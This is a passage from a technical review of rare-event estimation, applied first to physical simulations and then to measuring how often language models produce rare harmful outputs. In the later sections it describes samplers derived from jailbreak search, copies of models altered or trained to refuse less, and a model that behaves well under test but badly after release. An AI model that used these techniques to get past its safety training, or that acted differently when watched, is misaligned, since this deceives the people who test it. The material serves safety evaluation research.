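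The estimate is still unbiased, since the proposal gives every value a positive density. A draw below −4.8 would have a weight of at least 7 × 10¹⁵, and one such draw in a run of 570 would push the estimated probability above ten trillion. Averaged over all possible runs, these huge estimates exactly offset the underestimates from the other runs. But the chance of such a draw in any given run is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so in practice every estimate will be too low.

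*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this example. As the two regions move further out, the sampler's true relative error grows exponentially, but the error a researcher would calculate from the draws grows only slowly. The estimate settles on the probability of the region the sampler visits.

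### What the usual checks miss

Researchers often judge a run by its effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as precise:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size can expose a bad proposal. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks, which takes 15 days if everything goes to plan. With random task times it takes 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70. One plausible proposal quadruples the average time of every task, but 10,000 draws from it had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the total weight. Slowing only the four tasks whose delays always hold up the whole project worked much better. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an error of about 1%.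 Naive sampling would have needed about 1,200 times as many draws for the same accuracy. In an earlier naive run of 10,000 draws, the project took more than 70 days twice, which gives an estimate about six times as high.

The check only measures how uneven the weights are among the draws the researcher has. In the two-region example, the effective sample size of the draws inside the event is about 85 out of 570, the same as with one region.

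*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) explains why checks of this kind are weak. A small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate result, because the variance estimate comes from the same draws and misses whatever they missed. The paper proves that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the variance check will probably pass for every problem, however hard. That sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the objection is conceptual. But the paper also gives an ordinary example in which the estimated error stayed fairly small for up to a million draws and was misleading about the actual error.

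They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs. This detected the problem in their example, but they also construct a case where it fails. Suppose the proposal picks one of a million points uniformly at random, while the real distribution puts half of its probability on a single point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. In 99% of runs of 10,000 draws, the sampler never draws that point. All the weights are then equal, so the check passes even though the sampler has missed half of the probability.

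When the researcher can calculate both densities exactly, another check is whether the average weight over all draws is close to 1, as it should be. In the case with a million points, the average is 0.5, which reveals the missing half. This check is much less useful for rare events, because missing a region with a probability of one in a million lowers the average weight by only one in a million, which is too little to notice.

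Looking for other regions directly helps more. In the normal example, a researcher could first study the milder event that $Z$ is above 2 or below −1.92. A thousand naive draws would produce about 23 cases above 2 and 27 below −1.92, showing that the proposal needs to cover both sides. This works only if the extreme failures have milder versions that happen in the same way.

### Proposals with several parts

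A proposal can be a mixture that draws from one distribution some of the time and from another the rest. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends including the original distribution as one part. If half of the draws come from it, no weight can be larger than 2, so a single huge weight can't distort the estimate. A short run can still miss a region of the event, because the original distribution rarely produces draws there. A mixture with one part for each region works far better, but the researcher has to know the regions first. The table compares four samplers on the two-region event, whose true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

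| Draws come from | Typical estimate from 570 draws | Draws needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| The original distribution | 0 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| A normal centred at 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Half the original, half a normal centred at 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Half a normal centred at 5, half one centred at −4.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 690 |

Software can also search for a proposal automatically. The popular cross-entropy method draws a batch of cases, moves the proposal towards the most extreme ones, and repeats. Owen used it to estimate the probability that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable could exceed 6, with equal probability, but the proposal moved towards only one of these two possibilities, so the estimate was about half the true value.

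### Upper bounds from a neural classifier

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) accounts for missed regions by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. The method first learns a set of scenarios that is certain to contain every failure, then measures the probability of that set.

The certainty comes from assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a failure scenario more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. For example, if a certain pattern of braking by the car in front causes a crash, braking harder at any of those moments must also cause one. So any scenario that is no more extreme in any respect than a known safe one is also safe. The safe scenarios found in a batch of simulations therefore mark out a region that contains no failures.

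The boundary of that region is very jagged, which makes importance sampling inefficient. The researchers therefore train a neural network to separate failures from safe scenarios, then lower its threshold for predicting failure until everything it still classifies as safe lies inside the definitely safe region. Its predicted failure set then includes all the real failures and some false alarms. An optimisation program searches this set for the most likely point in each part, and importance sampling draws from a mixture with one component at each point. The search can be exhaustive because the network's boundary is made of flat pieces.

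With a poor classifier, the bound is looser but still valid. With high probability, the estimate is at most a small chosen fraction below the true failure rate. The guarantee requires monotonicity and a known, light-tailed distribution of scenarios, and the researchers must be able to sample from an altered version of that distribution.

In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, one setting had a true failure probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. The method did well with a mixture of two normals. The new method's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though it started from the single-normal version's samples, which had missed a region.

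The driving test simulated a car following a human-driven car for 60 seconds. The human driver's throttle changed at random every four seconds, so each scenario consisted of 15 random numbers. The car behind used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations for keeping a safe distance. Naive sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Arief and colleagues report that their method needed 1,000 simulation runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for naive sampling.

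Nobody knew the true crash rate in this test, so the test could not confirm the bounds directly. The only evidence for monotonicity was plots of a few pairs of the 15 numbers, and the researchers describe the driving problem as only close to monotone. The method seems well suited to systems with a few inputs whose effects engineers understand, but it is hard to see what "more extreme in every respect" would mean for a chatbot's input text.

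### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a formula for how much more likely the proposal makes each scenario. Multilevel splitting doesn't. It divides the way to a rare event into intermediate levels and estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before. If $g$ measures how close a scenario comes to disaster, and $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_6$ are the levels, then

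$$P(g > \gamma_6) = P(g > \gamma_1)\prod_{k=2}^{6} P(g > \gamma_k \mid g > \gamma_{k-1}).$$

To estimate a probability of one in a million, a researcher can use six levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth:

1. Run 1,000 random simulations and set the first level so that the 100 most extreme exceed it.
2. Discard the other 900, and make ten copies of each of the 100.
3. Change the copies at random, so that they differ from each other but still follow the right distribution above the first level.
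4. Set the second level so that 100 of the new 1,000 exceed it, and repeat until there are six levels.

The sixth level then has an estimated probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million, after about 6,000 simulations. If the simulations in each round were independent, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product would have an error of about 23%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 32,000 simulations, compared with 100 million for direct simulation. In practice the error is larger because copies of the same simulation resemble each other.

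Splitting can also miss regions, because the algorithm may discard simulations on a route to disaster that looks harmless at first. In the two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

### An AI forecast to steer a climate model

Heatwaves have this problem, because the weather ten days before one may be cool. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI weather emulator to decide which simulations to copy. The simulations come from PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model that is fast enough to run 50,000 times as a check. The emulator is a neural network trained on 100 simulated years to imitate PlaSim.

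The event was a very hot week in early August over either France or the US Midwest. The researchers started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from almost identical states. Ten and five days before the target week, and again at its start, the emulator used each run's current state to make 100 forecasts of that week's temperature. The average forecast was the run's score. The algorithm tended to copy high-scoring runs and stop low-scoring ones, and it gave each copy a slightly different starting state.

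It also tracked a weight for each run. If the algorithm expects to make four copies of a run, each copy gets a quarter of the run's weight. This makes the estimated probabilities unbiased whatever the scores are.

The new method's estimates from 400 runs agreed with those from 50,000 direct runs for return periods up to 50,000 years, or a probability of one in 50,000 per summer. Estimates from 400 direct runs were accurate only for return periods up to about 50 years. Applying extreme value theory to 400 direct runs gave ranges that contained the right answer but were up to four times as wide as the new method's for events with a probability of about one in 10,000. When splitting used the current temperature as the score, its estimates levelled off at return periods of about 100 years, which falsely suggested that heatwaves could not get any hotter.

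Lancelin and colleagues measure the speed-up as the number of direct runs that would give the same precision, divided by 400. The speed-up was more than 100 for a one-in-10,000 event in the Midwest. In France it peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events, perhaps because the emulator has no information about soil moisture, which seems to matter more there. These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten repetitions of the experiment.

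They also leave out the emulator's computing time, which was substantial in this test. The emulator ran only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, and each run needed 100 forecasts at each of three dates. By a rough calculation, the forecasts took about ten times as much computing time as the PlaSim runs, which would cancel most of the gain. The case for the method therefore depends on using it with more detailed climate models, which can be thousands of times slower than an emulator.

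### Why ranking is easier than estimating

The researchers also ran the emulator by itself 50,000 times and counted the heatwaves. The resulting probabilities were wrong even for events expected once a decade, though the emulator was still good enough to guide the sampling.

To steer the simulations, the emulator only has to rank the runs by how likely they are to become very hot. At each step, the algorithm subtracts the average from the scores and divides by their spread, so an emulator that made every forecast five degrees too hot would lead to exactly the same copies. If the emulator ranks some runs wrongly, the algorithm wastes simulations and the estimate becomes noisier, but the physical model still determines how hot each run gets and the weights still correct for the copying. When the researchers replaced the emulator's forecasts with PlaSim's own, the estimates became more precise.

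The emulator still has to give high scores to every important route to the event. Splitting by current temperature used the same unbiased weights but missed the worst heatwaves. An emulator that gave low scores to one kind of heatwave could cause the same error, which would be hard to detect without the 50,000 direct runs. Repeating the whole experiment with a different score is a sensible precaution, because a large difference between the two results would show that sampling with at least one of the scores had missed something.

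These probabilities describe heatwaves in PlaSim, the physical model, and the study did not test how well PlaSim reproduces real heatwaves. They are also conditional on the weather on 2 July. For France, the researchers chose the starting state that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. A "50,000-year" heatwave in this experiment is therefore one that would occur once in 50,000 repetitions of that summer.

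## How accurately can a language model's own rare outputs be estimated?

Researchers can rerun a language model many thousands of times, which they can't do with a real summer. With a small model, they can find the true probability of a very rare output by brute force and then check the estimate from a method that uses less compute. The best methods are often within a factor of about ten for outputs as rare as one in a billion, but only for simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, in small models. For harmful replies from chatbots, brute force has confirmed the estimates only down to about one in 10,000.

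### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton built the benchmark that later work uses. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a small transformer output a particular target token. The benchmark has three transformers, with one, two and four layers. They always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton defined eight ways to generate random inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Some produce English or Spanish words, others produce hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and all of them draw each token independently.

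To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs from each recipe. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per recipe with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average in that many runs, so naive sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

### Searching for inputs that produce the target

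Two of their four methods use importance sampling, so they need a proposal distribution that makes the target token common. The independent-token sampler adjusts each position of the input separately. For every position $i$ and every token $x$ that could go there, it uses the model's gradients to calculate a score $s_i(x)$ for how much that token would raise the target's logit. It then draws tokens from

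$$q_i(x) \propto p_i(x)\, e^{s_i(x)/T},$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the token's original probability and a smaller $T$ favours high-scoring tokens more strongly. The scores depend on the rest of the input, so the method alternates between the two steps. It draws 256 inputs, updates the scores, draws another 256 from the new proposal, and averages the reweighted counts after 256 rounds.

This sampler can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, for example, no single token has a high score by itself. The random-walk sampler therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit $M_t(x)$ and uses the proposal

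$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In the long run, this rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution. The method discards the early part of each walk because those inputs may still depend on the starting point.

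The suggestion step comes from a program for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become an estimator this way if one can calculate the weights.

### Extrapolating without an example

Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target output, which can be impossible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. No known search could find an input with a given hash, but if the output is treated as random, the probability of that hash is about one in 2²⁵⁶.

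Their other two methods apply this idea to activations, the numbers inside the network. Quadratic Logit Decomposition works on the last hidden vector, from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the hidden vectors.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
3. Find the vector closest to the average that would make the model output the target.
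4. Split every recorded vector into a part $a$ that points in that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and count the share of combinations that produce the target.

The last step creates 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial vectors from 65,536 real ones. The computer doesn't have to check them individually, because for each $b$ the values of $a$ that work form a single interval.

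If $a$ and $b$ contribute equally to the event, the method needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ runs to detect it, or about 32,000 when $p$ is one in a billion. If only $a$ matters, recombining doesn't help. The method also assumes that the two parts are independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the samplers. This suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

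The fourth method, a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and uses the fit to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

### How close the estimates came

The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. The first row shows the loss from using the best possible constant estimate for every token in a recipe, which stands in for naive sampling.

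| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method would get a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 3.8 times too low, or if all were 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. On the four-layer model, these correspond to a typical error of a factor of 5 for the random-walk sampler, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for the constant. The constant does fairly well because the true probabilities span only four orders of magnitude, so a guess in the middle is off by at most a factor of 100.

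The random-walk sampler was best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But its results varied a lot between recipes. On the four-layer model, its loss was 0.55 for prompts with a simple pattern to continue and 2.19 for random Spanish words.

All these scores include the correction that Parulekar and Liu object to, a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $q$ with $aq^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss separately for each method and recipe. They corrected each token's estimate using a formula fitted to the other tokens, so the token's own true probability did not affect the correction. But the constant $b$ turns an estimate of zero into a plausible small probability, and choosing it well requires the true probabilities of many similar tokens.

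### Splitting in activation space

In a July 2026 follow-up, Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this correction and added a new one that applies multilevel splitting to hidden vectors. The new method starts with 2,000 vectors from real inputs and computes the target's logit minus the highest other logit for each. At each level, it keeps the 40% of vectors with the largest differences and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves every vector through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the vector below that level. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels, since $0.4^{23}$ is about 10⁻⁹.

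The random steps must follow the true distribution of the hidden vectors, but nobody knows that distribution far out in the tail. Parulekar and Liu assume that, after rescaling, each of the 512 coordinates independently follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Under this strong assumption about the tail, a coordinate exceeds 5 about once in 500 cases, compared with once in 3.5 million for a normal distribution. The method may also reach vectors that no text could produce.

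They tested the assumption on 12 hard targets with hexadecimal inputs, counting an estimate as a failure if it was at least a thousand times too low. There were no failures with three degrees of freedom, one with five, six with ten, and 11 with a normal distribution. Letting the coordinates be extreme together, instead of independently, removed the one failure at five degrees of freedom. The choice made little difference on two other recipes. As with any extrapolation, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed tail, which the researchers could choose here using more common tokens whose probabilities they knew.

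### Why the best method depends on the penalty

The next table uses Parulekar and Liu's own loss. It treats underestimates and overestimates about equally at $\alpha = 1.5$ and penalises underestimates much more heavily at $\alpha = 2$, with a large but finite penalty for an estimate of zero.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting in activation space | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
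| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| Independent-token sampler | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampler | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Without the correction, the two importance samplers go from best to worst, because they often find no input that produces the target and return zero. Their good scores in the original experiment therefore depended on the correction, which replaced those zeros with sensible estimates.

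The ranking of the other two methods reverses when $\alpha$ changes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is right on average but has larger errors in both directions, and at $\alpha = 2$ a few large underestimates can determine which method ranks higher. An estimate a thousand times too low has a penalty of about 990, so one such estimate per hundred tokens adds about 10 to the average loss, which is more than Quadratic Logit Decomposition's entire loss on the one-layer model.

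Quadratic Logit Decomposition is not necessarily better at estimating the probability of rare dangers. A method that tends to overestimate is useful to someone who fears missing a danger, but so is multiplying a more accurate estimate by a safety factor. A fairer comparison would multiply each method's estimates by the safety factor that suits the penalty for errors.

The advantage of splitting also depends on rarity. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was better than splitting on the two larger models, even at $\alpha = 1.5$. Splitting was also slower, taking about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 72 and 132 seconds for the samplers and 1.3 seconds for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which reuses the same recorded vectors for every token.

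Repeating a run doesn't reveal these errors, because a method could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still give almost the same answer every time. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in error.

### From single tokens to whole responses

A harmful reply is usually many tokens long, and chatbots normally choose tokens at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the query and estimated its elicitation probability, the chance that a random response is harmful. They tested five open-weight chatbots on 313 harmful requests and used a small language model to judge the responses.

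Testing each request only once can make a model look safer than it is. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely token, the judge labelled the reply harmful for 1.6% of requests. When it generated 10,000 replies to each request by random sampling, the judge labelled at least one reply harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model in this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

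Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer replies by sampling from a copy of the chatbot whose activations they have altered so that it refuses less often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. Each of these probabilities is a product of token probabilities, so small differences accumulate. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the altered copy does, the reply has a weight of about 131.

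The researchers limit the weights by blending the altered model with the original at every token and by returning to the original partway through the reply. Blending token by token is a weaker safeguard than Hesterberg's mixture, in which the sampler picks one distribution for the whole draw. With an equal blend, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 2, but 20 tokens together can still produce a weight of a million.

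The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, which naive sampling with the same number of replies would usually estimate as zero. Angell and colleagues got similar reductions for two other faults, inventing facts and flattering the user.

This check covers a limited range because the brute-force estimates come from 10,000 replies per query. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 happens about once in 10,000 replies, and a single occurrence is compatible with any probability from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The researchers also left out queries that produced no harmful reply in 10,000, which are the ones with the rarest failures. Their method gives some queries probabilities of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹², but the experiment does not show that these estimates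 have the right order of magnitude. If the altered model never produced one kind of harmful reply, the estimates would be too low, with no sign of the error.

### Rewriting a story from a random point

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from physics called transition path sampling. They studied an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length.

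The method repeatedly revises one story. It cuts the story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text. The researchers increased the strength of this preference in ten stages, then combined the stories from all stages into one estimate of the original distribution. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

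For comparison, the researchers generated 4.2 million stories directly. A one-in-a-million event turns up about four times in a sample that size, so the sample can check the estimates only down to roughly that probability. For rarer events, the evidence comes from the estimation runs themselves. When the researchers doubled the length of these runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they conclude that the estimates there are probably the right order of magnitude.

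The method also shows what the rare outputs look like. Many of the least readable stories had broken down into a syllable repeated dozens of times, for example in an animal's name. The model gave this nonsense a fairly high probability compared with other hard-to-read text, which would surprise someone who expected difficult stories to have long, scholarly sentences.

The approach needs a score that improves gradually as a story gets closer to the event. Readability provides one, but "the reply contains working instructions" is either true or false. Even with a score, a walk that changes one story at a time can get stuck. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested such a walk on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it never produced them.

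### Training a model to produce the event

Yang and colleagues' own method also uses importance sampling, but they create the proposal by training a copy of the model until the event becomes common. The event is too rare to provide a training signal, so they use a stand-in that is easier to measure. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The stand-in could be the probability of a delete command at each step, even though most delete commands are harmless.

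If the trained copy of the model samples too broadly, it wastes samples on harmless responses, which add zero to the estimate. Sampling too narrowly is more dangerous, because training may steer the copy away from some routes to the event, and any response that takes such a route then gets an enormous weight. The method therefore uses a penalty to discourage the copy from departing further from the original model than necessary. It strengthens or relaxes this penalty according to how uneven the observed weights are, but those weights can't reveal routes that the copy never takes.

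This is the best-tested of the methods for whole responses. Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Every event had an independent reference estimate. For GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, an estimate based on 128 samples was within a factor of about 16 of the reference in 95% of repeated runs, on average.

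When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. Precise estimates still take a lot of computation. Naive sampling needs 10¹⁰ responses to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 10%, and an eight-hundredth of that is more than 12 million.

### Splitting partial responses

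*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that works on unfinished responses and leaves the model unaltered. The method generates many responses in parallel, pauses at set points, and groups them by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal activations, which can contain clues to a response's safety long before the response is finished.

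Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and only ten look dangerous. The method might continue with 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 from the other 990. The 500 copies of the dangerous responses split the ten's total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. Liu and colleagues prove that the final estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, and show that good groups make it more precise. In their tests on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient than naive sampling.

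Responses sampled from the original model remain usable if the definition of harm changes. Researchers can relabel them and get an unbiased estimate for the new definition, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of harm may seldom produce another. However, splitting can copy only partial responses that the model has already produced. If every harmful response begins with a word that has a probability of one in a million, a set of 1,000 partial responses will almost never include one that begins with that word.

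### The methods compared

The table gives the ranges in which researchers could check estimates against brute force or independent reference values. The errors aren't strictly comparable because each study measured them differently.

| Method | Models | Range checked | Cost of an estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 72 to 132 seconds | Factor of 4 to 8 after the fit; often zero without it |
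| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 seconds, plus 65,536 shared runs | Factor of 7 to 9 after the fit; too high without it |
| Splitting in activation space | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | About 400 seconds, plus 65,536 shared runs | From a factor of 5 to over 1,000, depending on model and inputs |
| Importance sampling with altered activations | About 1 to 14 billion parameters | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | 500 to 1,000 responses | Close to brute force for most queries |
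| Transition path sampling | 8 million parameters | Down to about 10⁻⁶ | About 4 × 10⁸ tokens for a whole distribution | Probably the right order of magnitude in the tail |
| Iterative unalignment | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Down to 10⁻⁹ | 128 responses, plus training | Within a factor of 16 in 95% of runs (GPT-2, below 10⁻⁷) |

The models in these tests are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The events with the lowest confirmed probabilities are also the simplest, since a program can check without error whether a token appeared.

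### When the judge makes mistakes

No program can check without error whether a reply is harmful, so researchers use an automated judge, and at low rates its false positives can outnumber the real events. Let $p$ be the true probability of a harmful response, $s$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a fraction

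$$sp + (1-p)f$$

of all responses. Suppose $p$ is one in a million, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is one in a thousand. The judge flags about one response in a thousand, so the estimate is a thousand times too high, and only about one flagged response in 1,100 is really harmful. The 10% of harmful responses that it misses hardly matter by comparison.

Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error, and their data give a rough idea of how large that error is. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 refusals. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged something for only 18% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate for this model can't have been much above two in 100,000. That rate is low enough for estimating probabilities near one in 10,000, but it could far exceed a probability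 of one in a million.

Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate $f$ and subtracting it is rarely practical for such small probabilities. By the rule of three, showing that $f$ is below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million harmless responses without a false alarm. It is easier to have people read the flagged responses and keep only the real cases. Importance sampling helps because it produces a few hundred flagged responses that include many real cases, instead of thousands that are almost all false alarms.

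Altering the model can also hide the judge's mistakes. The judge might wrongly flag harmless refusals, and a copy that seldom refuses produces few of them. An importance-sampling estimate may therefore leave out false alarms that a brute-force count includes, so if the two disagree, the brute-force count isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Which inputs?

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution of inputs it was calculated for. Wu and Hilton draw every input token independently, which makes the importance-sampling weights easy to calculate but produces text that no user would write. They suggest using a second language model to generate more realistic inputs.

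For a fixed query, the choice of wording can affect the probability of a harmful answer more than all the errors in the table. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to change the meaning or trick the chatbot. For one hostile question, the estimated probability that the chatbot Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for one of the paraphrases it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Naive sampling can't confirm the smaller number, but it did confirm that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produce harmful replies after far fewer samples.

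The overall rate is an average over everything that users ask:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x).$$

If one person in a thousand used the riskier wording of that question and everyone else used the original, the overall rate of harmful answers would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of them would come from the riskier wording. A more precise estimate for the original wording would make no difference to this total. Knowing how people phrase their requests would matter much more, especially since people who want a harmful answer will look for wording that produces one.

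Wu and Hilton also propose using inputs that don't resemble real traffic to check for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly only after its release. A tester could choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible input from real use at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. The estimate wouldn't predict how often catastrophes would happen after release, but any value clearly above zero would be a warning, provided the definition of catastrophe is too strict for a model to meet by accident.

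## Can small tests predict rare failures in large deployments?

Developers usually test a chatbot on hundreds or thousands of queries, but after its release people may send it billions a day. If one query in a million causes a failure, the test will probably miss it, but at that volume it will happen thousands of times a day. In February 2025 Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting such failures from the test results. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 queries would be, most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. If the test lacks some rare, risky kind of query, the forecast can be far too low without any sign of error.

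### Three kinds of risk

A single reply shows only whether the chatbot failed that time. The elicitation probability $p(x)$ measures how likely a random reply to query $x$ is to show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get only harmless replies throughout a test, even though one has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the other 10⁻⁴.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for $n$ deployment queries:

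- The *worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among them.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the chatbot answers each query once, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$.

All three depend on $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast of the worst-query risk is $Q(n)$ itself. The behaviour frequency is $1/n$ for the $n$ at which $Q(n)$ reaches the threshold.

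### Extending a line

A straight line through the probabilities would eventually pass 1, so the method first converts each one to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, so every score corresponds to a valid probability. The method then assumes that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type from extreme value theory. Far enough out, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ then falls exponentially:

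$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score stands for a share of about one in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100. To forecast further out, set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$-\ln n = a\psi_n + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

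The original paper prints $\ln n - b$ in the last formula, which appears to be a misprint. The restatement by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, has the sign shown here. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold.

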